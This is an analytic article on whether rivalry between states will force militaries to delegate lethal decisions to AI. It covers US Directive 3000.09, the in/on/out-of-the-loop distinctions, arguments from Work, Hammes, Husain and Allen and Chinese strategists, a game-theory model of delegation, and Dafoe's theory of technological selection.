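# How Inevitable Is AI Autonomy under Competitive Pressure?

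## What is said to be inevitable

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have used such weapons since 1980, when the United States put into service the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. For decades these weapons fired mostly at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Artificial intelligence now lets militaries build machines that recognise targets in more crowded and changeable settings, and headquarters software that proposes targets faster than a staff of analysts could.

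Many officers, officials and analysts expect rivalry between states to push military autonomy much further, whether or not anyone likes it. They argue that if one side lets machines decide in a second what a human staff decides in minutes, the other side must do the same or lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that senior US defence officials have stated that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Other scholars and campaigners answer that governments can choose not to develop such weapons. The two camps are often arguing about different claims, because "autonomy" and "inevitable" each have several meanings.

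### Autonomy by function

Most modern weapons automate something, such as navigation or flight control, and few people object. The dispute is about a few functions closer to the killing: searching an area, identifying what is there, selecting a specific target, and attacking it. Wider command decisions sit above these functions and include which kinds of target may be attacked, where forces go, whether to escalate, and whether to fight. A machine can perform any one of these functions without performing the others.

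Selection is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes NATO target selection as a long process of narrowing rather than a single choice. The alliance's governing council settles which sets of targets staffs may consider. Intelligence officers then build up a file on each candidate, reviewers check that it is a lawful military objective, commanders rank the remaining targets, and the crew confirms just before firing that the object in front of them is the one on the list. A deployed weapon takes over only the last steps. For example, people choose the search area for the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters while looking for radars, and set the category of target by loading a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy then searches the area, compares the signals it detects with the library,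 and attacks an individual radar that matches, without further human approval. Sari concludes that a definition should be based on this division of labour between operator and system.

A single drone strike can show the roles people can have in an attack. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a typical Ukrainian or Russian attack with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. The drone might also carry software that recognises armoured vehicles.

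With a human *in the loop*, the software marks a vehicle on the pilot's screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch only if the commander approves that vehicle. With a human *on the loop*, the software picks the vehicle and begins the attack, which goes ahead unless the pilot watching it aborts. With the human *out of the loop*, the commander chooses the road, the hour and the type of target, and the crew sends the drone to find and hit armoured vehicles there. After that, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack.

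The same drone can move from the first position to the last in one flight if jamming cuts the link and the software carries on. A human on the loop can veto an action only if there is time to do so, so a pilot with half a second to abort is effectively out of the loop.

### When approval becomes a formality

Much military AI does not fire weapons, such as decision support software, which recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Project Maven, a US programme, identifies objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to propose targets. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons, which apply force themselves, because at least one human decision comes between the software's output and an explosion.

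The human can have little real control over that decision. Sari observes that some automated processes leave the choice open, while others reduce the operator's part to confirmation. The software sifts thousands of candidates and shows a few, perhaps with a confidence score. The approver sees neither the raw data nor the rejected candidates, the list is long, and others are waiting. The approver needs a reason only to refuse a target. In *Governing Acceleration*, published in the Oxford Political Review, Anisha Mohammed argues that under these conditions disagreement starts to look reckless and delay incompetent. She reasons from reported cases and does not count how often approvers say no, which would be the most useful figure.

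NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, relays accounts that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to organise 1,000 US attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because their data was outdated. An officer who checks a target against the same list cannot catch such an error, whether a person or an AI made it.

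Delegation, which means handing a decision from a person to a machine, can happen by policy or only in practice. A state may officially keep a human in the loop and still let a machine make most of the decision.

### Directive 3000.09

Much of the international debate borrows its definitions from the US Defense Department, which issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks,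 but not a model of tank. The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons to a human out of the loop.

Gubrud (2015) credits the definition with disposing of arguments about free will, because it classes as autonomous any weapon that can act without further human intervention, even while somebody is watching it. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records the 2012 wording as "human operator". The revision dropped "human", but this matters less than it might seem because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

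Every system's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles from this review, and its deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy does not cover cyber capabilities.

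The Defense Department's Directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, stresses both points in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the wording supports Horowitz. He would stop talking about loops entirely, because the term suggests continuous supervision that even today's guided missiles do not have.

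It is harder to say what "appropriate" judgment requires. Horowitz imagines an operator launching a missile where communications have failed. The missile looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm, and nobody can call it back. He finds human judgment in the commander's authorisation and the operator's launch. If that is enough, almost any weapon that an accountable person sends out will meet the standard. The US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) faults the revision for keeping old ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Allied wording is no stricter. The Cove, an Australian Army site, cites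 "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. A government could therefore leave many more decisions to machines without breaking its own rule.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will come into its view. Sari points out that if the missile can strike any member of a class within a wide search area, it moves toward autonomous selection. The hardware may be identical, so a rival can't easily tell from outside which kind it faces. Even close allies classify the same weapon differently. Britain suggested in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets without selecting them, while Horowitz treats it as a clear example of an autonomous weapon.

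Critics disagree about how broad the definition is. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) stresses that it is broad enough to include mundane systems that are decades old. The CSIS paper finds the usual reading too narrow, because people picture a drone or a missile when the software that directs hundreds of them may be choosing the targets. It would count any such software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without a human operator. The question is somewhat urgent because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days.

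### Speed and rivalry

The case for speed usually starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the "OODA loop". In a duel between aircraft, the pilot who completes the cycle faster changes the situation before the other has responded to the last change. Advocates of autonomy apply this idea to whole armies. They argue that human approval adds seconds or minutes to the "decide" step, so a rival who removes it gets ahead. This conclusion holds only if approval is the slow part of the cycle, rather than finding the target or flying to it, and if the time gained is worth more than the extra mistakes. Boyd himself put great weight on orientation, which means making sense of what one sees, and a machine that misreads the scene will act on its mistake sooner if the cycle is faster.

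Competitive pressure is the expected loss from not adopting something that a rival has adopted or may adopt. In its simplest form, it is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the rival will have a weapon and *L* is what a state would lose by facing that weapon without one of its own. A government that weighed nothing else would adopt the weapon whenever *p* × *L* exceeded *C*, the losses from adoption, including money, accidents and unlawful killings. If *L* is 10, *C* is 4 and *p* is one half, the pressure is 5 and the government adopts the weapon. If a credible agreement cut *p* to one quarter, the pressure would fall to 2.5 and the government would not adopt it. Since *p* is an estimate, fear of a rival's programme can create as much pressure as a real programme. A state can also respond to the pressure without imitating its rival. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that the United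 States will have to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. Such a response could be a jammer or a decoy that lowers *L*.

### Four claims under one word

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means that *the technology will exist*. By the Directive's definition it has existed for decades, so the open question is whether machines will be able to do harder tasks. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine software that reliably recognises enemy ships or planes than software that judges whether a person is a combatant. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and does everything else on board, but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" is a lower standard than "true end-to-end edge autonomy". If, after years of well-funded work, machines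 still failed at a task against enemies who hide and deceive, that would be evidence against the claim that the technology will exist.

The claim that *someone will use it* requires only one user, so proving it would show little about what the great powers will do. The Harpy nearly proves it for weapons that hunt radars. For more ambitious machines, people often cite Libya, where a United Nations panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, reportedly used against retreating forces in March 2020, as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that the panel's account does not establish that the drones carried out the whole selection process on board. The claim is unlikely to be refuted, because that would require a long period in which many states and armed groups could have used such weapons and none did, with enough inspection to be sure of it.

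The claim that *all major powers will use it widely* matters far more. Evidence against it would be a major power that has the technology, faces a rival that fields it, and still confines it to narrow roles for many years. A state that abstains because it lacks the means is no evidence against the claim, and one that abstains without facing a rival is only weak evidence. "Widely" also needs a careful definition, since a navy can automate its last defence against missiles without automating its offensives.

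The strongest claim is that autonomy *will spread to every military decision and nobody will be able to reverse it*. A single lasting exception would disprove the first half. The obvious candidate is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop, but this will be a lasting exception only if such promises hold when a machine could do the job faster. If a state withdrew a working autonomous system for some reason other than having a better one, that would be evidence against the second half. News of another autonomous drone is relevant to the first two claims but barely relevant to this one.

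Each of the four claims can also mean either that something will happen whatever anyone does or that it will happen unless incentives change. The American officials' warning is conditional. If the United States and its rivals all meant to build such weapons only after another did, none would have to start. Horowitz's argument is conditional too. He calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A radio link that no enemy could cut would remove that reason, though it would not make humans any faster.

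A single well-documented exception is enough to refute the unconditional version. Testing the conditional version requires identifying the incentive and checking whether states behave differently when it weakens. Mohammed calls talk of inevitability misleading because technology does not determine how political authority responds. Her objection succeeds against the unconditional version. A defender of the conditional version can agree that governments are free to choose, and still expect them to make the same choice as long as holding back leaves them worse off than going ahead.

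## The argument that speed will force humans out of decisions

The expectation that rivalry will push people out of military decisions is older than modern AI. Thomas Adams (2001) made an early version of the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly. Adams argued that new weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would together make battle too complex for people to follow.

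He began by noting that soldiers had always fought mainly against enemies they could see and hear, and that even gunpowder only let them launch projectiles with more force. Radar let crews fire at a mark on a screen. Cruise missiles then flew missions that had once needed a pilot, and the Phalanx gun could search, track and fire by itself. Each machine did one job better than a crew, and nobody at any point had to decide that people should leave the battlefield.

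Speed, number and size cause different problems. A fast weapon leaves the defender no time to consult anybody. Large numbers overwhelm attention, since an officer who can approve one attack carefully cannot approve a thousand at once. A tiny weapon that can carry a powerful processor no longer needs a link to a distant one. At that point, the difference between machines that assist with attack decisions and machines that make them "is a matter of programming", Adams wrote in a passage quoted by *Aviation Week* in December 2001.

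Official plans seemed to support this forecast, though it has proved more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing. In 2000 a US Senate committee added $246.3 million to a defence bill to speed up work on uncrewed systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Yet in 2015 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, still described sending an uncrewed system first through a breach as a goal for the next ten years (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

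### Robert Work's question

Work wanted machines to help people decide, and he thought this would beat full automation. One of his examples was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers defeated both grandmasters and machines. He expected authoritarian governments to choose differently. He suggested that if they saw their own people as the weak link, they would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", as Soviet planners had when they designed a network of sensors and missiles.

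In March 2016, Work told an audience in Washington that one of two things keeping him awake was the prospect of adversaries giving machines lethal authority, "and how will we respond to that", according to Government Technology's *Pentagon Eyes Deep Machine Learning in Fight Against ISIS*. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy official, repeated a sharper version of Work's question on the 80,000 Hours podcast: if competitors turn to machines whose decisions are bad but faster, how would the United States respond? The question remains even if sceptics of AI are right that machines have worse judgment than people, provided that a poor decision now beats a good one that comes too late.

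Work believed that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he had already allowed exceptions. He wanted a machine to protect troops who came under attack "at machine speeds". He cited Israel's Iron Dome, which predicts where each incoming missile will land and ignores those heading for empty ground. In the US Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, he also cited missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. He gave another example from electronic warfare, in which the machine kills nobody. Pilots used to bring home recordings of unfamiliar radar signals, and engineers would later produce countermeasures. Two research programmes aimed to let software find a countermeasure during the same flight.

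iHLS's *Pentagon Concerned About Killer Robots* quotes Work's rule for these exceptions: the United States would delegate only in "things that go faster than human reaction time". An exception defined by speed has no fixed border. As missiles get faster and drones more numerous, more fights fall inside it without anybody changing the policy. After he left office, Work told the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, so "you've got to delegate to machines".

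Some of Work's colleagues were more pessimistic. In a 2016 news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, worried that Work was too optimistic about teams of humans and machines beating robots without oversight. Kendall said that US forces take care not to kill civilians, but he did not expect every adversary to do the same. If that care takes time, less careful adversaries have an advantage. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior US officer, spoke of a "Terminator Conundrum" and asked who would want to cross the line first.

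### "Human starts the loop"

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, accepts the point about speed but rejects the idea that people will vanish from war. In his 2018 essay for The National Interest, *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right*, he describes a unit facing several missiles at once, some of them supersonic. An operator in the loop slows the response even by just accepting each of the machine's recommendations. An operator on the loop lets the machine fire immediately but can't analyse its actions quickly enough to stop a mistaken one. Hammes concludes that neither arrangement works in such fights. He proposes a third, "human starts the loop", which he considers a better name for what others call a human out of the loop.

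Under this arrangement, people make their decisions beforehand. The designers of an anti-tank mine make the trigger weight high enough that only a heavy vehicle will set it off. The programmers of a modern sea mine choose the sounds, magnetic field and water pressure that identify a type of ship. Crews with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, choose the conditions for automatic fire before they deploy, and would choose different ones for the Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. They can still interrupt the system once it is running, but they know they may be too late, so they work hard on the settings.

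If Hammes is right, speed forces people out of the last seconds of an attack, while they still choose the area, target type and conditions. Those choices are a large share of the decision, but making them in advance requires people to foresee the situation. If a crew sets its rules in the morning without considering airliners, the rules will not account for one that strays off course at noon.

When operators have minutes or hours to decide, as in the US drone strikes of recent decades, Hammes calls a human in the loop "the only acceptable system". He still considers the widespread use of autonomous weapons inevitable, based on a broader theory that competition leads states to adopt any weapon that is practical, affordable and useful to them, with some exceptions among weapons of mass destruction.

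Five years later, in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, Hammes added two pressures, jamming and the number of drones, that have little to do with reaction time. Russian and Ukrainian forces both jam the radio links between drones and pilots, and a drone that needs no link is immune to such jamming. Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots. Hammes expects that thousands of drones could soon be in the air at once and considers autonomy the only practical way to use that many. He calls full autonomy the "logical conclusion" of the contest between drones and jammers.

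Neither pressure fully supports that conclusion. Software that flies the drone saves most of the labour, and one officer could still approve targets for several aircraft. Jamming prevents human approval only if it must come after launch, which is true for a moving tank but not for a bridge. Hammes himself notes that Ukrainian crews also respond to jamming by flying lower and looking for gaps in its coverage.

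Hammes's moral argument is harder to dismiss. He finds it difficult to imagine a less ethical choice than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. If a government keeps requiring human approval for attacks in order to protect civilians, its own soldiers may die as a result, or it may lose the war.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the argument much further. In "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, they imagined swarms of autonomous weapons making decisions in real time on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). In a later book, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent"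 from the OODA loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of decisions with no further human input.

Husain and Allen expect AI to help armies as much through better coordination as through quicker reactions. A small force can defeat a larger one if it gathers at a weak point, strikes before the enemy can reinforce, and scatters again. Human staffs find this hard because they have to choose the place, estimate how soon help will reach the enemy, assign the targets and time every unit's movement. Software could do all of that almost at once, then repeat it elsewhere. Because it doesn't tire and is cheap to copy, an army would never run short of the capacity to plan.

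Some of this is overstated. Drones still need time to fly to the chosen point, so the loop cannot shrink to nothing. An army that copies a planner with a poor understanding of the enemy also copies its mistakes. Scharre makes a more careful claim in Big Think's *Hyperwar*, that if large-scale swarming proved successful, other militaries "could be forced to follow suit to survive". He thought this was probably decades away, if it came at all, though he expected small drone swarms soon. Husain has since become less cautious. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Hyperwar Ascendant*, he writes that militaries around the world seem to accept hyperwar as a fact.

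Chinese military writers reached a similar idea partly because of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that influential strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) took the match as proof that machines could do the kind of planning that war requires. Some PLA thinkers went on to predict a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop."

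Kania found no settled Chinese view. PLA commanders tend to distrust subordinates and to concentrate authority at the top, which could make them welcome software that replaces junior officers' judgment or make them reluctant to give software control. Kania thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely, and reported that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the PLA's top science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine humans with machines. That is close to Work's position, and it fits badly with his prediction about authoritarian governments. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* notes that some Chinese phrasing closely parallels Work's, although the same strategists expect autonomous systems gradually to replace soldiers at the front.

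The resemblance comes partly from the rivalry. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, the US programme that Work promoted to counter Russian and Chinese precision weapons with AI and autonomy. They feared their forces would fall a generation behind. Kania urged the US military to treat the PLA as a true peer competitor. Each side could therefore find signs of the other's intentions in writing that was partly a reaction to its own plans.

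### The argument step by step

These writers differ in how far they go, but together they support an argument with seven premises.

1. In some fights, the side that decides sooner gains an important advantage. (Empirical)
2. In those fights, waiting for human approval is what slows a side down. (Empirical)
3. A person who cannot step in before the machine acts does not control that action. (Conceptual)
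4. Machines decide well enough that the time they save is worth more than the mistakes they add. (Empirical)
5. A capable rival will delegate, or is likely enough to do so that a government must plan for it. (Empirical)
6. No other measure, such as decoys, jamming, armour or an agreement, would make up for the lost time at a bearable cost. (Empirical)
7. A government that expects to lose by keeping human approval will give it up. (An assumption about how governments behave, which history can test)

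It follows that capable governments will delegate in those fights. The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to the fights described in the first premise. To extend it to war as a whole, an advocate would have to show that most military decisions resemble missile defence.

Speed may not force humans out of decisions in every kind of conflict. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) reports that Boyd's critics think the loop describes combat between aircraft but offers little help with nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. In those conflicts a government may gain by waiting, because it can gather more information and the opponent has a chance to back down. How much time a human has to decide in each kind of conflict needs to be measured.

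Human approval is also not always the slowest step in a decision, and software can shorten the steps before it. One example, given by Work, is the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which combines data from all around the aircraft so that the pilot can decide sooner. Axios's *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), which reported his views, described success in battle as depending on faster decisions made with the aid of algorithms. A force can use such aid and still keep a person in charge. Removing the person gains it nothing more unless the last second or two matters.

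Whether machines decide well enough depends heavily on the task. Johnson considers automation an asset where the information is good and the judgment fairly predictable. Calculating where a rocket will land is such a task, because the rocket follows the laws of motion. An enemy commander is less predictable because he can change his plans. Work made the same objection to full automation in 2015, observing that automated systems rely on algorithms built from old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing its strategy. AI has improved enormously since then, but an enemy still has every reason to look for the situations that its opponent's software handles worst.

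Advocates give the least attention to alternatives such as jammers and decoys. Even if every premise so far is true, the decision to delegate still depends on how large the advantage is compared with the danger.

### A game of delegation

Suppose two equally strong states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep human approval or delegate decisions to AI. The game is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

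If both states keep human approval, each scores 0. Each state that delegates creates a risk of accidents and unintended escalation, which lowers *both* states' scores by *c*, since both would suffer in a war that neither wanted. A state that delegates alone gains *g* from being faster and scores *g* − *c*, while its slower rival loses *b* and scores −*b* − *c*. If both delegate, neither is faster and each loses *c* twice, once for each state's delegation, so each scores −2*c*.

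The risk to both sides has some basis in experience. Scharre draws a comparison with stock markets, where trading programs act in milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes" before people could intervene. He fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation will change sea power* describes a scenario in which automated Chinese and American fleets set off an escalation in the East or South China Sea before their human operators can step in.

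With *c* fixed at 3, the size of the speed advantage changes the game completely.

| Advantage of speed | Lone delegator | Its rival | Both delegate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 5, *b* = 5 | 2 | −8 | −6 each | Both delegate |
| *g* = 2, *b* = 5 | −1 | −8 | −6 each | Both keep approval, or both delegate |
| *g* = 2, *b* = 2 | −1 | −5 | −6 each | Both keep approval |

When *g* and *b* are both 5, each state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. It gets 2 rather than 0 if the rival keeps approval, and −6 rather than −8 if the rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and end up with −6, although both would have preferred the 0 they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and advocates of the speed argument usually have it in mind. A promise to hold back would not help, since each side would gain by breaking it.

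When *g* is 2 and *b* is 5, being slower still brings a large loss, but being faster brings only a small gain. A state that delegates alone now scores −1, so it has no reason to go first. If its rival delegates, it will follow, because it scores −6 by delegating and −8 by keeping human approval. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. The outcome is stable if both sides keep human approval or if both delegate, but keeping human approval is better for everyone. Each government needs confidence that the other will not delegate.

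When *g* and *b* are both 2, keeping human approval is the best choice whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps approval, a state scores 0 by keeping it too and −1 by delegating. If the rival delegates, those scores fall to −5 and −6. The rival's delegation leaves the slower state worse off, but delegating in response would lower its score further.

A general rule covers all three cases. Let *q* be the probability that the rival delegates. If the rival does, delegating improves a state's score by *b* − *c*; if the rival does not, it changes the score by *g* − *c*. On average, delegating pays when

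*qb* + (1 − *q*)*g* > *c*.

In the assurance game this becomes 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 3, which is true when *q* is more than one third. A government should therefore delegate even if it sees only a 40 per cent chance that its rival will. If the rival reasons in the same way, both governments will abandon human approval even though both preferred it. Work's question and the Chinese writing on singularity could each lead to this outcome by raising *q*.

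Mistakes about the risk matter just as much. Suppose that *c* is 3, but engineers persuade both governments that it is only 1. With *g* at 2 and *b* at 5, each government believes that delegating alone would earn it 1, and that delegating is better than being left behind. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are actually in an assurance game, so both delegate. Each then loses 6 instead of the 2 it expected. A developer who overstates a weapon's reliability can therefore create the pressure that seems to justify using it.

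The game also assumes that two automated forces are exactly twice as dangerous as one. They may be more dangerous than that, because each would react to the other's errors at full speed. If this interaction lowered each side's score by another 3, two delegators would score −9 each. Even with *g* and *b* at 5, a state facing a delegating rival would then do better to keep human approval and accept −8. In the stable outcome, one side would delegate and the other would hold back, and each would want to delegate first.

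In every version of the game, speed helps a side that delegates when the other does not. Yet in one version neither side should delegate, so a speed advantage alone does not make delegation unavoidable. Whether a side should delegate depends on how large the advantage is compared with the risk, and that varies by task. In a warship's last defence against missiles over open water, *b* may be the loss of the ship, while *c* is small because there is little else in the sky to hit. When officers have hours to consider a drone strike, *g* and *b* are close to zero, so even a small risk is reason enough to keep a person in the loop.

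## The argument that competition selects technologies over time

The delegation game describes one decision by two governments. A broader theory covers many decades, in which governments that made different choices trade, compete and sometimes fight. Even if each chooses freely, nearly all could end up with the same technologies, because those that first chose differently later change their minds or lose a war.

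This theory belongs to technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops by its own logic and societies must adapt to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, found two claims in Marx's remark.

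One claim is that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. Heilbroner observed that inventors often reach the same result independently at about the same time, and that nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one also requires workshops that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and those came much later.

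The other claim is that a technology imposes a particular kind of society. Heilbroner was more cautious about this claim. Factories need managers and workers who keep fixed hours, but the Soviet Union had factories without capitalists. He settled for a "soft determinism", in which machines strongly influence how people organise work, but people also influence which machines they build. He thought technology felt most like an outside force in market economies, where inventions spread according to sales and costs, with little government direction. He deliberately left the technology of war out of his essay.

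### Dafoe's typology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, brought war back into the argument in a 2015 article on technological determinism. By then, most scholars used the term only to dismiss an opponent's claim. Dafoe treated determinism as a matter of degree. He defined a claim as more determinist the more it stresses that technology develops independently of what people want and changes how they live.

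Dafoe then separated several claims that critics had treated as one, and went through them again for 80,000 Hours in 2025. In what he calls *technological politics*, people build their aims into objects. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. An army that buys drones without radio receivers does something similar, because no officer can later call them back. *Technological momentum* comes from money and effort already spent, as in American cities laid out for cars. A third claim, which he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that societies drift from one unintended consequence to the next with nobody in control.

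All of these may be true of military AI, but none makes autonomy inevitable, because in each case a different early decision could have led to a different outcome. Dafoe used competition to explain why societies with very different values so often end up with similar technology.

### Choice in the short run, constraint in the long run

Scholars who study single decisions closely tend to conclude that people and ideas determine technology, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right, and compares them to people studying water. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples and the moon explains the tide, but someone who watches the ripples for a minute won't notice the tide.

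The US Navy's slow adoption of radio is a military example. According to Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023), the navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Personalities and rank matter in a history of those years, but over half a century the officers' resistance affected only when the navy adopted radio, since every major navy came to depend on it.

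Dafoe calls his explanation military-economic adaptationism. Historians had argued that a new technology merely opens a door, which people can choose not to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. Culture and personal taste still matter, but only in choosing among ways of living that can support themselves economically and survive an attack.

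Dafoe illustrates this argument with British electricity. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that Britain's small local power stations suited its idea of democracy because each locality controlled its own supply. They lasted until a wartime crisis made their cost excessive, and Britain then moved to a national grid. Dafoe named the Second World War in the interview and the First in his article. The First fits better because Parliament authorised the grid in 1926.

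In the 2015 article, Dafoe presents adaptationism as one case of a more general theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which many things, including war and an admiral's pride, can determine which technologies last. Theories that emphasise institutions and beliefs fit into the same framework. The two camps can then use evidence to argue about which influence was strongest for a given weapon over a given period.

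### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Competition can spread a technology by destroying those who lack it. Tanisha Fazal reports in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Elimination was therefore once common, though it has been rare since 1945. She finds that a state's survival has depended largely on political geography and on changing norms about conquest. If states died mainly because of their location, their deaths are weak evidence about whose weapons were better.

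Scholars disagree about how much protection the norm against conquest provides. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a book by Lemke finds that defeat raises the risk of state death, and that the post-1945 norm seems to have helped unrecognised territories such as Somaliland more than sovereign states. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling, but calls Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine an outlier. The elimination of states may therefore become more common again, though probably not among the great powers, since nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state.

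Imitation requires only that a government see a rival do better. Japan's Tokugawa rulers had turned away from firearms for about two centuries when American steamships arrived in 1853. Within decades, Japan had copied Western industry. Governments also copy countries they admire, and they tend to admire powerful ones. Dafoe concedes that this makes it hard to separate the effects of competition and prestige.

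Through anticipation, a government adapts before anything has gone wrong. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel rather than build plane after plane and watch them crash. Armies use war games, exercises and intelligence reports in the same way. Anticipation matters most between nuclear powers because it requires no war, and Dafoe notes that fear of falling behind an adversary can still push governments to reform.

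But anticipation also leaves Dafoe's theory open to criticism. A wind tunnel is useful because engineers can compare its results with planes that fly. An army that has not fought a comparable enemy for decades has little to compare its war games with, so it may prepare for a war unlike any it would actually fight. Dafoe accepts that one could then attribute its choices to an ideology of military greatness. When nothing corrects a government's beliefs about competition, his theory is difficult to distinguish from the view that beliefs shape weapons.

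### Selection among nuclear powers

The theory works best when rivalry is strong, the technology brings a real advantage, others can see the results, and selection has enough time to work. These conditions hold unevenly among nuclear-armed states that rarely fight one another.

Rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is intense, but a nuclear deterrent limits how much the loser could lose. A state with slower drones might lose a fleet or fail to protect an ally, but it is unlikely to lose its capital unless its rival's machines could also find and destroy the deterrent. When the interviewer suggested that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, has little need to plan its cities around the threat of invasion, Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot.

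An advantage also has to survive the enemy's response. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, applies the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy to robotics and AI. If he was right, people will continue to offset deadlier weapons by changing how they fight, and battles may still bring heavy losses without a decisive result. A brief advantage can win a battle but puts little lasting pressure on others to adopt the same weapon.

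Whether governments can see results depends on what they want to copy. The war in Ukraine lets them see which drones hit their targets, but they cannot easily see whether a person approved the attack. A side may also win an engagement more because of its jammers or artillery than because of its software, so a government could copy the autonomy without copying what caused the success.

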